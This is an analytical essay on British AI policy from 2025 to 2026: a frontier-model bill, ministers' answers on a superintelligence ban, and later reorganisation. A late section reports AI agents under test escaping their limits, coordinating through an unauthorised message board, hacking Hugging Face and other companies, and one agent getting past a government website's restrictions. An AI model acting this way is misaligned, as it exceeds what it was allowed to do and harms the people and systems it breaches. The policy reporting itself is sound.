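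### Whether existing regulators are enough

The government says that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Data protection, competition and equality law already apply to AI, and Lloyd also cited the Online Safety Act. She argued that regulators know the companies, consumers and risks in their sectors better than a central body would. A single AI regulator for legal services, for example, would risk duplicating existing work and creating uncertainty, she said. In January 2026 the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

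Other peers warned about the cost of new rules. In November 2025 the Conservative Lord Ranger, who advises AI companies, cited an unnamed analysis that he said showed the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20 per cent fall in the formation of AI companies there and could cost up to €500,000 a year for high-risk systems. Lord Young, also a Conservative, argued that more paperwork would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. These are fair concerns about a law covering every business that uses AI, but they apply much less to one aimed at a handful of frontier developers, which can easily afford compliance departments.

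Holmes wants the broader kind of law. He says AI is already rejecting young job applicants who don't know that software made the decision and have little redress if they find out. People also deal with AI in schools, hospitals and the tax system, and he thinks they should be able to rely on the same principles in each. He argues on his website that sector regulators lack the capacity, the expertise and apparently the enforcement tools to regulate AI. In the Lords, he asked Lloyd what happens in an area with no competent regulator.

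Holmes's own private member's bill, introduced in November 2023 and again on 4 March 2025, would create a central AI Authority and put principles for AI into law, according to Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation* and the law firm's later article on the bill. Camrose opposed the first version for the Conservatives in 2024. A central authority might notice gaps between regulators sooner than the regulators would, but it would not necessarily have the power to halt a training run.

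Some regulators have admitted that they are struggling. Holmes wrote in Computer Weekly that the equality, data protection and online safety regulators told Parliament's human rights committee in early 2026 that the technology was changing faster than traditional regulation could. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had been frozen for more than a decade. More money and staff might solve much of that problem without a new authority, but they would not give a regulator powers that Parliament had never granted it.

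The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants comprehensive legislation. In July 2024 it welcomed the line in the King's Speech but called it only a first step, according to Tech Monitor. Its director, Gaia Marcus, later warned that "wait-and-see" turns into "whack-a-mole", with government dealing with harms one by one as they appear. The institute's research found that 89 per cent of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 72 per cent would feel more comfortable with AI if there were specific rules for it. Ministers can't easily claim that voters oppose regulation, but the polling is little help in deciding which law to pass, because someone who wants protection from a biased hiring tool may have no view on how the government should treat frontier training.

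Much of the argument between Holmes and the government is about how AI is used, where ministers have a reasonable case for relying on specialist regulators. A financial regulator is better placed than a general AI authority to judge a lending model. But Labour's manifesto pledge was about the companies that develop the most powerful models, and the government's argument is much weaker there. Lloyd herself said only that "most" AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and Narayan spoke of "the vast majority". Frontier models are the obvious exception, as the Conservatives partly conceded in their 2023 white paper.

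Watson gave the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic decided not to release to the public because of its dangerous capabilities. He said a company more interested in profit might have released it. Young drew the opposite lesson. Anthropic had voluntarily let AISI evaluate Mythos, which suggested to him that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. The news about Mythos 5.1 three months later made Young's example much less convincing.

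The voluntary system has nevertheless produced some results. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings, a more definite claim than Donelan could make in 2024. This suggests that AISI can do useful work without legal powers when companies cooperate. A law could keep that arrangement and compel companies only when they refuse to cooperate.

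The Conservative Baroness Harding proposed a slower alternative, a commission modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into embryo research, followed by two rounds of policy papers. She thought this would build public trust and avoid hurried legislation. Warnock began work in 1982, but Parliament did not pass the resulting Act until 1990. A commission could take its time over what society should let AI do while ministers introduced a short testing bill.

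The case for such a bill has become stronger since Labour promised it in 2024. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the pledge relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, and that AI had reached that point by August 2026. Labour left the bill out of its programme just after the Mythos tests had strengthened the evidence of danger.

On 16 July 2026 a peer reminded the government that AISI could not compel companies to engage with it. The minister replied, "we will legislate where we need to", and said the government would act if it found gaps in regulation or the law. Vallance had described such a gap in April 2025, when he set out the bill's scope.

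## Ministers' answers on banning superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. MPs and peers began asking ministers about superintelligence within days. Over the next seven months, ministers mostly replied that the government was studying the technology and that existing regulators were doing their jobs.

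### The statement and ControlAI's campaign

The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely, and until the public strongly supported building it. The ban was narrower than the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because companies could have kept training more powerful models short of superintelligence, but it could have lasted far longer. The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords in January that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed.

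One of them, a former Defence Secretary, set out a British version of the plan in a commentary for RUSI. He wanted Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Another signatory, writing in LabourList, quoted OpenAI's statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. That statement is about deployment, so a company can agree with it while continuing to build such systems.

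ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, had recruited more than 100 MPs and peers to support its campaign by the end of December 2025. Lord Clement-Jones listed its proposals as a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on certain dangerous capabilities, proof of safety before deployment, and licences for advanced AI. In the short text they signed, the parliamentarians asked ministers to keep their promise of binding regulation, so a signature did not necessarily mean support for a ban. ControlAI has also published a draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence.

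ControlAI helped several peers prepare for the debates that followed, and they thanked it in their speeches. Its help partly explains why the same quotations kept coming up. Peers could also cite the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, whom ministers could hardly dismiss. In October he had warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control".

### The written answers

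Two days after the statement appeared, the Conservative Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had assessed the risk of superintelligence to national security. Baroness Lloyd replied on 7 November, in an answer published by UK Parliament, that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". AISI's role was to gather evidence on the risks, including the possible loss of control over autonomous systems. She did not say whether the government had carried out an assessment.

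Lloyd and Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, used much of this wording again over the following months.

| Answered | Questioner | Question | Substance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Baroness Eaton (Conservative) | Has the government assessed the risk of superintelligence to national security? | Lloyd: the possibility "must be taken seriously"; AISI is gathering evidence |
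| 12 November 2025 | A peer | What powers are ministers considering over superintelligence that threatens national security? | Lloyd: same wording; existing laws apply to AI; further steps "where required"; no power named |
| 3 December 2025 | An MP | How will ministers ensure that superintelligence is monitored and regulated? | Narayan: same wording; AISI is gathering evidence; further steps "where required" |
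| 17 December 2025 | Lord Robathan (Conservative) | What risks does the development of superintelligence pose? | Lloyd: same wording; AISI studies weapons and loss of control |
| 17 December 2025 | An MP | Has the minister considered the merits of mitigating risks from AI that evades human control? | Narayan: many experts take the risk seriously; AISI is funding research |
| 14 January 2026 | An MP | How could ministers delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thinks could help people make weapons of mass destruction? | Narayan: procurement law and laws on chemical and biological incidents; no power to stop a release named |
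| 21 January 2026 | An MP | What is the department doing to develop safety mechanisms for AGI? | Narayan: same wording, applied to AGI |
| 23 February 2026 | An MP | Is Britain's AI regulation adequate? | Narayan: regulation at the point of use for the "vast majority" of systems; support for regulators |
| 5 March 2026 | An MP | How does the department define loss of control, and do other departments share the definition? | Narayan: no definition given; legislation where evidence shows "serious gaps" |
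| 20 May 2026 (oral) | An MP | Are voluntary commitments enough, and will ministers introduce enforceable international standards? | Narayan: existing rules, new powers over chatbots, and AISI |

Officials often reuse approved wording, and here the repetition shows that ministers were giving an agreed policy rather than their own opinions. But the questions differed, and the wording did not answer all of them. When a peer asked which powers ministers were considering, Lloyd's answer of 12 November listed existing laws. She did concede that the most advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks", which is a common reason for giving them their own rules.

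On 14 January, Narayan answered an MP who had asked what the government could do if AISI found that a model seriously risked helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to UK Parliament, Narayan said that the Procurement Act 2023 could keep risky suppliers out of the public sector and that other laws protected against chemical and biological incidents. The Act would let a government department refuse to buy the model, but everyone else in the country could still use it. The other laws can be used to punish someone who makes a weapon, but would not delay the release of a model that helped them. Narayan did not say that ministers lacked the power to stop a release, but the question gave him reason to mention such a power if he knew of one.

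In his answer of 5 March, published by UK Parliament, Narayan described AISI's research into loss of control without defining the term. AISI's researchers presumably have working definitions for their experiments, but a minister who says he will act on evidence of a danger also needs to be able to say what would count as evidence.

### Two exchanges in January

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, raised the subject in the Lords on 8 January 2026 in a question for short debate, a timed discussion that ends without a vote. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it. He thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass, a crossbench peer, feared there might be less time than that.

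His fellow Conservative Lord Goldsmith suggested how a government might enforce a ban. Advanced AI depends on chips that are made with a small number of specialised machines and installed in very large data centres, some in Britain. He asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers. She argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems in which "no one is responsible", and that a ban on superintelligence would not solve that problem. Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the Conservatives in opposition, wanted an internationally agreed definition of AGI before anything else. He noted that the House of Lords Library had needed to include one in its briefing for the debate.

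Lord Leong, the government whip who replied, directly answered none of Fairfax's three requests. Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record, quotes him as saying that "safety is not about stopping progress" but about keeping human control over advances. He warned that without a shared scientific understanding of these systems, governments might either underreact to threats or overcorrect against innovation. When Clement-Jones asked whether regulating the use of AI gave developers "a free pass", Leong replied that AI had several levels, including infrastructure, data and models, and that ministers were still working out which to regulate. This reply was more candid than the written answers, because he admitted that the government had not decided whether to regulate the models.

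On 26 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligence. Lloyd began by saying that people still disagreed about how to define it and whether it was achievable. She later reported AISI's finding that AI capabilities had risen sharply over 18 months and that continued growth was "almost certain", according to Parallel Parliament. The former Defence Secretary Lord Browne pointed out that some of the people developing superintelligence had repeatedly asked for tighter controls, and argued that a lack of regulation could hold back innovation. Lloyd agreed that regulators needed more capacity and expertise, but did not take up the developers' request.

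*Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, mocked the exchange and compared the peers to the emperor Caligula declaring war on the sea. The columnist doubted that any government could halt the advance of AI. Lloyd had not made that argument, and she described international collaboration as critical, which would make little sense if governments could have no effect.

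### Lord Hunt's case for a moratorium

Three days later Hunt asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on the development of superintelligence. He quoted AISI's December warning that in a worst case humanity could suffer a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". He argued that the companies could not be expected to slow down by themselves, because each feared that its competitors would build superintelligence first. Governments faced similar pressure, he said, because the major powers wanted AI for their armed forces. But none of them, including Trump's America and China, had an interest in losing control of its own weapons or infrastructure. He said this shared interest could support a treaty.

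Hunt admitted that 2026 was a poor time to propose one. But he said countries had agreed on nuclear arms reductions in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and in the 1990s on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which more than 98 per cent of nations have ratified. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos the previous week that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt thought Britain should take Hassabis at his word.

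His immediate requests were modest. He urged ministers to start discussing an agreement with other countries, and to consider safeguards so that development went ahead "only in a safe and controllable manner". A government could have agreed to the talks without committing to a moratorium.

His precedents support part of the case. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, presumably the one he meant, shows that hostile powers can accept inspectors on each other's military sites. But such agreements can fail, as this one did when the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The negotiators of both treaties could name the weapons they were banning, and many governments doubted that chemical weapons were very useful militarily. Superintelligence, by contrast, does not exist yet, and its developers promise enormous benefits.

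Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and wrongly said that every country had signed it within two years of 1987. About two dozen countries signed at first, and ratification became universal only in 2009. The protocol is still a good example of a treaty that began with the main producers and spread. It also had the advantage that manufacturers could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals.

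His better argument was about the government's preference for regulating how people use AI. He said a regulator cannot control the use of something "more intelligent than the regulator just sector by sector". If a system can evade human control, the rules have to apply before anyone builds it.

Another supporter, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger, said an AI system might redesign itself too quickly for people to intervene, and that even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe would be unthinkable in aviation. He called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", but accepted that enforcement would be even harder than agreement. Foster wanted verifiable commitments from every major country developing AI, and suggested starting talks in the Commonwealth. The Bishop of Hereford, whose speech led the Church Times report *Peers debate merits and dangers of super AI* (2026),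 cited Thomas Aquinas on the vices that great minds are capable of. He argued that good decisions depend on wisdom and love as well as intelligence. He thought a moratorium was the only safe course until people could build those qualities into machines, along with safe ways of shutting them down.

### The case against

Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said he had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He did not explain why in the four minutes he spoke. He described a five-level scale for AI from researchers at Google DeepMind. A system at level 1 matches an unskilled person, while one at level 5 outperforms every human. The researchers apply the scale separately to narrow systems, which do one job, and to general ones. AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is already a level 5 narrow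 system, but Tarassenko put general AI at level 1.

Lord Patel, another crossbencher, opposed moratoriums partly because medicine needs tools like AlphaFold. Confining a moratorium to general superintelligence helps to answer this objection, because AlphaFold would remain legal. Such a moratorium might still delay discoveries that only a more general system could make, and lawmakers would have to define which systems count as general.

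Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that such agreements work only if everyone follows them. He said nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and large, visible facilities, yet North Korea still acquired them. He thought superintelligence would be easier to develop in secret, and that whoever developed it first would probably win everything. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda winning than about the West doing so, and rejected "a one-sided moratorium".

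Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, so part of this argument does not apply to his proposal. The nuclear comparison also supports Hunt more than Markham acknowledged. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later only nine do. The agreements failed to stop North Korea, but they probably helped to keep the number low. Markham's point about secrecy is stronger in the long run. Frontier training currently needs data centres that no terrorist group could build. But if researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips, inspectors will have more and smaller sites to look for each year. A moratorium would then need controls on research or ever stricter limits on computing power, and Hunt proposed neither.

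Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president and would probably obstruct others. She suggested that Britain prepare anyway by requiring AI researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report and audit their use of AI. This would be a useful first step, because officials would need such information to enforce a moratorium later.

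Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, wanted Lloyd to confirm that the government had "no plan to suppress" superintelligence. He thought the urge to discover was ingrained in people and the AI revolution should not be held back, but he doubted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, could cope with it.

### The minister's reply

In her reply to the debate, which Parallel Parliament (2026) gives in full, Lloyd never used the word "moratorium" or gave Stevenson the assurance he wanted. She described the work of Ofcom and other regulators, AISI's tests and its research on keeping AI under control. She also cited the international network of AI testing bodies that AISI coordinates and British support for new United Nations bodies on AI. She said the government was "prepared to step up to the challenges of AI", but that she could not speculate about legislation.

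Lloyd closed with the government's main argument. Britain intended to be a global leader in developing and deploying AI, and "this is the way that will keep us safest of all". She said being competitive would give the country resilience, because it mattered who built the models, data and infrastructure. She then listed the main parts of Starmer's growth programme. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her response as a dismissal of Hunt's proposal. That is a fair reading of its effect, though Lloyd raised no objection to a moratorium itself. Tarassenko had said it would be unenforceable and Neville-Jones had said Washington would block it, but Lloyd made neither argument.

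### From February to May

On 3 February the Labour peer Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and then turned to the government's progress with its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Berger said that leading AI companies had repeatedly broken their safety pledges and asked when regulation would come. Leong said ministers would legislate "where necessary".

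Tarassenko asked for AISI and the Turing Institute to convene a working group on the rapid progress towards superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), Leong replied that AISI was testing frontier models "against clear red lines, including autonomous self-replication and deception", but he did not say what would happen to a model that crossed one. He also said that AISI had carried out more than 30 such tests in the last couple of months. He had probably confused this with the number of models AISI had tested since it was founded, which he had given as 30 in January. When Viscount Colville asked about copying a Californian requirement for developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model, Leong talked about skills and small businesses instead.

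MPs got much the same response on 20 May. One asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of existential risk, and whether he would introduce enforceable international standards. According to UK Parliament's record, he cited regulation at the point of use, new powers over chatbots and the work of AISI, but did not address international standards. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, then asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, because AISI's tests had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan said that many of those images were already illegal and that there were "ongoing conversations on further policy".

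### Whether ministers rejected a ban

None of these answers explicitly rejects a ban. Leong came closest on 8 January with his remark about not stopping progress, but he was describing what safety means, and a supporter of a ban could agree that the aim is human control. Lloyd came close on 29 January by presenting a different policy as the safest one. The written answers leave more room for a ban, since "further steps where required" could in principle include one.

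Ministers' answers left room for a ban, but mostly in theory. Ministers did not say that they were considering one, name a condition under which they would propose one, or ask any official body to study how it might work. Hunt and Fairfax had both asked for a diplomatic effort, but ministers did not promise either of them that they would raise the idea with another government. The government declined to propose a ban but avoided arguing against one. By contrast, Liz Kendall openly attacked calls to "Pause AI" in April, and the government turned down Alex Sobel's bill in September.

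By avoiding the argument over a ban, ministers did not have to deny a danger that AISI and MI5 had described, or annoy the companies and the Trump administration by considering one. Most of the reasons they gave were for doing other things. Parliament never heard the government's objections to a ban, so it could not test them.

### Uncertainty

Ministers were right that nobody knows when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. In the exchange of 3 February, Leong mentioned 2030, and the Conservative Lord Ranger said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Equally knowledgeable experts disagree. Tarassenko contrasted Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks it may be close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks today's language models will not lead to it.

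This is a good reason to be careful about drafting a criminal offence, since a legislator who can't define superintelligence may ban useful research by mistake or leave a loophole for developers. But it is a poor reason for not starting international talks. Suppose ministers thought there was a one in ten chance of superintelligence by 2030, and that an agreement would take five years to negotiate and bring into force. Even if they had started talks in early 2026, the agreement would have come too late for the case in which they needed it most. Waiting until experts agreed that superintelligence was near would leave no time to negotiate, whereas starting early would take up some diplomats' time if superintelligence turned out to be 20 years away.

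Leong spoke of two possible mistakes, underreacting and overcorrecting, but did not compare how harmful each would be. A government can repeal a ban that proves unnecessary, though it may lose investment and useful discoveries in the meantime, whereas the loss of control that AISI described would be irreversible.

### AISI's monitoring

AISI gives ministers knowledge that most governments do not have. Its Alignment Project funds research into building AI systems that reliably follow human intentions. The project's available funding rose from up to £15 million in December to up to £27 million in March. This is a real contribution to solving the problem that makes people want a ban, though Sovereign AI's budget of up to £500 million was about 18 times as large.

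Monitoring does not settle what happens after a bad result, as the answer of 14 January showed. Superintelligence also poses a particular difficulty, because a system able to evade human control could be dangerous inside the company that built it, before AISI ran its usual pre-release tests.

In February, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, reminded Narayan that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested. He replied that he would "never be in a position of complacency" and did not feel deeply confident. He still saw no reason to give AISI a basis in law, since no comparable body had better access to models before release.

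### Existing regulation

Existing law covers most uses of AI, but it deals with identifiable harms to identifiable people, usually after they have happened. That approach could not work for a catastrophe.

Narayan was more specific than his colleagues when he gave evidence to MPs and peers on 25 February. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system before deployment if they had found serious risks. According to the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the main example that came to mind was a law setting conditions for decisions made without human involvement. He said regulators elsewhere mostly checked compliance after release. She compared this with medicines, which need approval before release. He answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" and that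 AISI's early testing made up for the lack of prior approval.

The comparison with the internet works for AI as a general method of analysing data, but less well for the systems that AISI examines for their ability to help make biological weapons, because no government examines the internet for that. Unlike a medicines regulator, AISI cannot refuse approval.

Onwurah then asked whether the government had finished a review of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" at gaps across the whole field, though ministers had found a gap concerning chatbots and acted on it. Eight days later he told an MP in writing that the government would legislate on the basis of evidence "where any serious gaps exist". Without an overall review, ministers are likely to notice gaps after somebody has been harmed, as they did with online safety. They could miss that there is no rule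 on building superintelligence, even though peers had been pointing this out since the autumn.

### Safety through leadership

Lloyd's closing argument is the only one of the four that offers an alternative to a ban, and it has some force as an argument about dependence. Leong admitted on 8 January that American companies provided most of the leading models, and said that Britain had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere to secure access to them. Narayan told the human rights committee that the aim was "strategic leverage", which he thought a country could gain in stages. It would first obtain enough chips and other essentials, then buy them from a wider range of suppliers, and finally build some of its own. Such a country would be harder to cut off or overcharge.

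Using AI widely would not make Britain any safer from a system that nobody could control. If a company in California lost control of a superintelligence, British patients and civil servants who used AI every day would be in as much danger as people in a country that used none. British factories and data centres would not protect them either. Leadership in development could reduce the risk if British developers were more careful than their rivals and could persuade or compel those rivals to take the same care. Lloyd did not say how that would happen.

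Leadership is also compatible with seeking a moratorium. Lloyd's examples of leadership included the testing network and the UN bodies, where British officials could have raised the idea. She had also heard two speakers mention Hassabis's offer to support a pause if others joined, but did not respond to it.

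## Burnham's government and the AI agent incidents, July to October 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, after Keir Starmer resigned, and immediately reorganised the government's work on AI. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister under Starmer, became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet. Liz Kendall, who in April had called a pause "a double betrayal", lost her post as Technology Secretary, and Burnham abolished her department, DSIT. Most of its work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, according to *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* in The Straits Times. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister.

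Burnham had said little about AI before this, and he later admitted he had to be persuaded to give the AI minister a place in Cabinet. By September he was defending the decision, telling MPs it had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

Two people who had shaped the earlier policy disliked the reorganisation. Matt Clifford called the end of DSIT "a big mistake", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that officials leave when governments reorganise at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The change also gave little sign of a new view on a pause, since Burnham had promoted Narayan, who had written many of the non-committal answers on superintelligence under Starmer. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged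 with new business department*, Narayan calls AI "likely the most significant technology in human history" and accepts that the public is right to worry about jobs and the pace of change.

### Three incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got round the limits of the test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The American evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that versions of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a third incident, involving Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicines spending met restrictions on a government website and found another way in.

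Narayan used the Australian case to explain his concern. The agent's "task was benign", he said in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, yet it obtained information it had no authority to see, without anyone asking it to. The Australian government knew of no access to personal medical records. Ministers had usually illustrated the dangers of AI with criminals or hostile states misusing it, but nobody had misused the agent in this case. A British minister could easily imagine the same thing happening to a British website.

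The breaches at Hugging Face and the three companies happened while developers were testing their models, so a rule about public release would not have prevented them. A pause on training might not have prevented them either, because companies could have kept testing the models they already had. But it would have delayed more capable models while developers learned to contain the existing ones. The most direct remedy would be a legal standard for isolating models during tests, which Britain does not have.

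### What would make ministers legislate

In an August interview with Reuters, Narayan said the government could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public adequately. He said he cared about results and did not want to commit to one method of regulation. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* treated this as one of the clearest signs yet that ministers were prepared to legislate.

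Narayan's promise was weaker than Labour's in 2024, when the party offered voters binding rules without waiting for voluntary ones to fail. His condition was closer to the Conservative government's position in February 2024. He did not explain what evidence would meet the condition or who would decide whether it had been met.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask him whether the Hugging Face attack had met that condition. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". She also asked what reporting rules covered such incidents and how confident ministers were in developers' own safety tests.

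Onwurah also raised a possible conflict of interest. Clifford had taken a global lobbying job with Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds AI research. She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information he saw at the agency.

She requested a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it, but no published reply has been found. Narayan's letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne's business committee, which ruled nothing out, is probably the closest to an answer on legislation. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months, and then been offered a date when MPs would be away. This may have been just poor administration, but MPs need to be able to question AISI's staff because ministers rely on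 the institute's work when they argue that the voluntary system is adequate.

On 28 September, at the Labour conference, *Fortune* asked Narayan about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, Narayan said that people in the laboratories deserved to be taken seriously and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He recommended that countries "harden" their defences. Taken with his August interview, his comment on testing sounds like an argument for legislation, though he may have meant only that testing needed other measures alongside it, such as this.

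Better defences would help against cyberattacks and perhaps against biological weapons, but they would do much less against a system more capable than the people defending against it. Coxon was worried about such a system. Narayan thought the possibility remote, saying that getting from today's risks to an existential one required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe". Three days later he told PoliticsHome that the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (*There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). On 12 October he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", and by 2 December he was "incredibly worried" about human extinction. His language changed a good deal in just over nine weeks, but his policy on training frontier models stayed the same.

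### Losing access to American models

The US government was meanwhile putting the voluntary system under strain. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after officials learned of a way round their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells *Financial Times* reporting. In a Lords exchange on 16 June, recorded by UK Parliament, a peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic a deadline of less than 90 minutes. The minister pointed out that AISI had examined both models before their release. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to frontier models would affect Britain.

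Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described this as the company declining to submit its model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold it back, but had no confirmation.

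Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* provided stronger evidence of American involvement, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* explains that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

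If Anthropic was following Washington's wishes, as these reports suggest, the Mythos 5.1 case is weaker evidence about companies' willingness to cooperate than it first seemed. It had looked like a company walking away from a voluntary agreement, which Matt Rodda warned in 2023 could happen. A British testing law would also have helped less than its supporters might hope. A duty to submit models before their British release would not yet have applied, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain. If a model was about to go on sale, its developer would have had to satisfy two governments, and would probably have obeyed its own and delayed the British launch.

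On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after lobbying by Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called this a big win for Britain. The restored access was useful, and it suggests that a minister with Cabinet rank could get a hearing in Washington. But no law guarantees the access, and the dispute arose even though the two governments had said in their September 2025 technology deal that AISI and its American counterpart would work together.

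British ministers say they will legislate when the evidence requires it, and much of that evidence comes from AISI's tests. The US government can therefore withhold information that might persuade them, and could threaten to do so if Burnham supported a pause that Trump opposed. There is no sign that it has made such a threat, and it gave the security of American computers as its reason for the September request. Even so, a British government would have to consider the possibility before supporting such a pause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in July that nobody knew whether, or on what terms, Britain would have access to the most important AI capabilities.

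The June ban is also evidence that governments can restrain frontier AI. The White House got two of the world's leading models withdrawn from sale abroad at very short notice. The ban fell short of a pause, because it restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. It still showed that an American developer will comply quickly when its own government insists. A pause that included the United States would be backed by that authority, which Britain cannot supply.

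### "Do not release the system"

Narayan gave his first speech as a Cabinet-level minister on 12 October, at an Imperial College site in west London. The speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), begins with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it appointed four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he presented AISI, with more than a hundred technical specialists, as one.

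The comparison is less flattering to AISI than he intended. The Factory Act of 1833 gave its inspectors the right to enter mills and the power to punish owners who broke the rules, although Britain could not enforce its laws at the time. AISI's researchers know far more about their subject than the first four factory inspectors could have known about theirs, but in 2026 Britain had no law on frontier AI for them to enforce. They can examine a model only if its developer agrees, and they cannot penalise anyone.

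Narayan was more direct with developers than his predecessors had been. He told them to listen when their scientists warned of severe dangers and to investigate unexpected behaviour. "And if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he added, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

This was a request for companies not to release dangerous models, and it did not cover training. A developer could follow his advice fully and still use a model it could not control to help build the next one, or keep running tests like those that led to the July attack. An unreleased model could also be stolen. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told *The Guardian* that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

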